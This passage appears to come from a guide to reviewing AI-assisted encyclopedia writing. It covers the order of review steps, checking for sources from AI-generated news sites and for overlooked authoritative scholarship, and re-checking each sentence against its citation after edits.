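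Reviewers check wording last because adding a viewpoint changes how much space is left, so sentences have to be rewritten. A reviewer who started with the wording might polish a sentence and then delete it.

A person also has to check the quality of the sources. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 French-language news sites that the publication Next had identified as largely AI-generated. Checking only whether a source supports the text would miss this problem. Chatbots may also pass over the best sources. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, told Wiki Education's panel that they favor free web pages over authoritative books and paywalled scholarship. For the drinking-age paragraph, the reviewer should check whether a major book or research review is missing before settling the weights.

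After the last edit, the reviewer should compare every sentence with its cited passage again, because an edit for balance or tone can change a sentence's meaning so that the passage no longer supports it.
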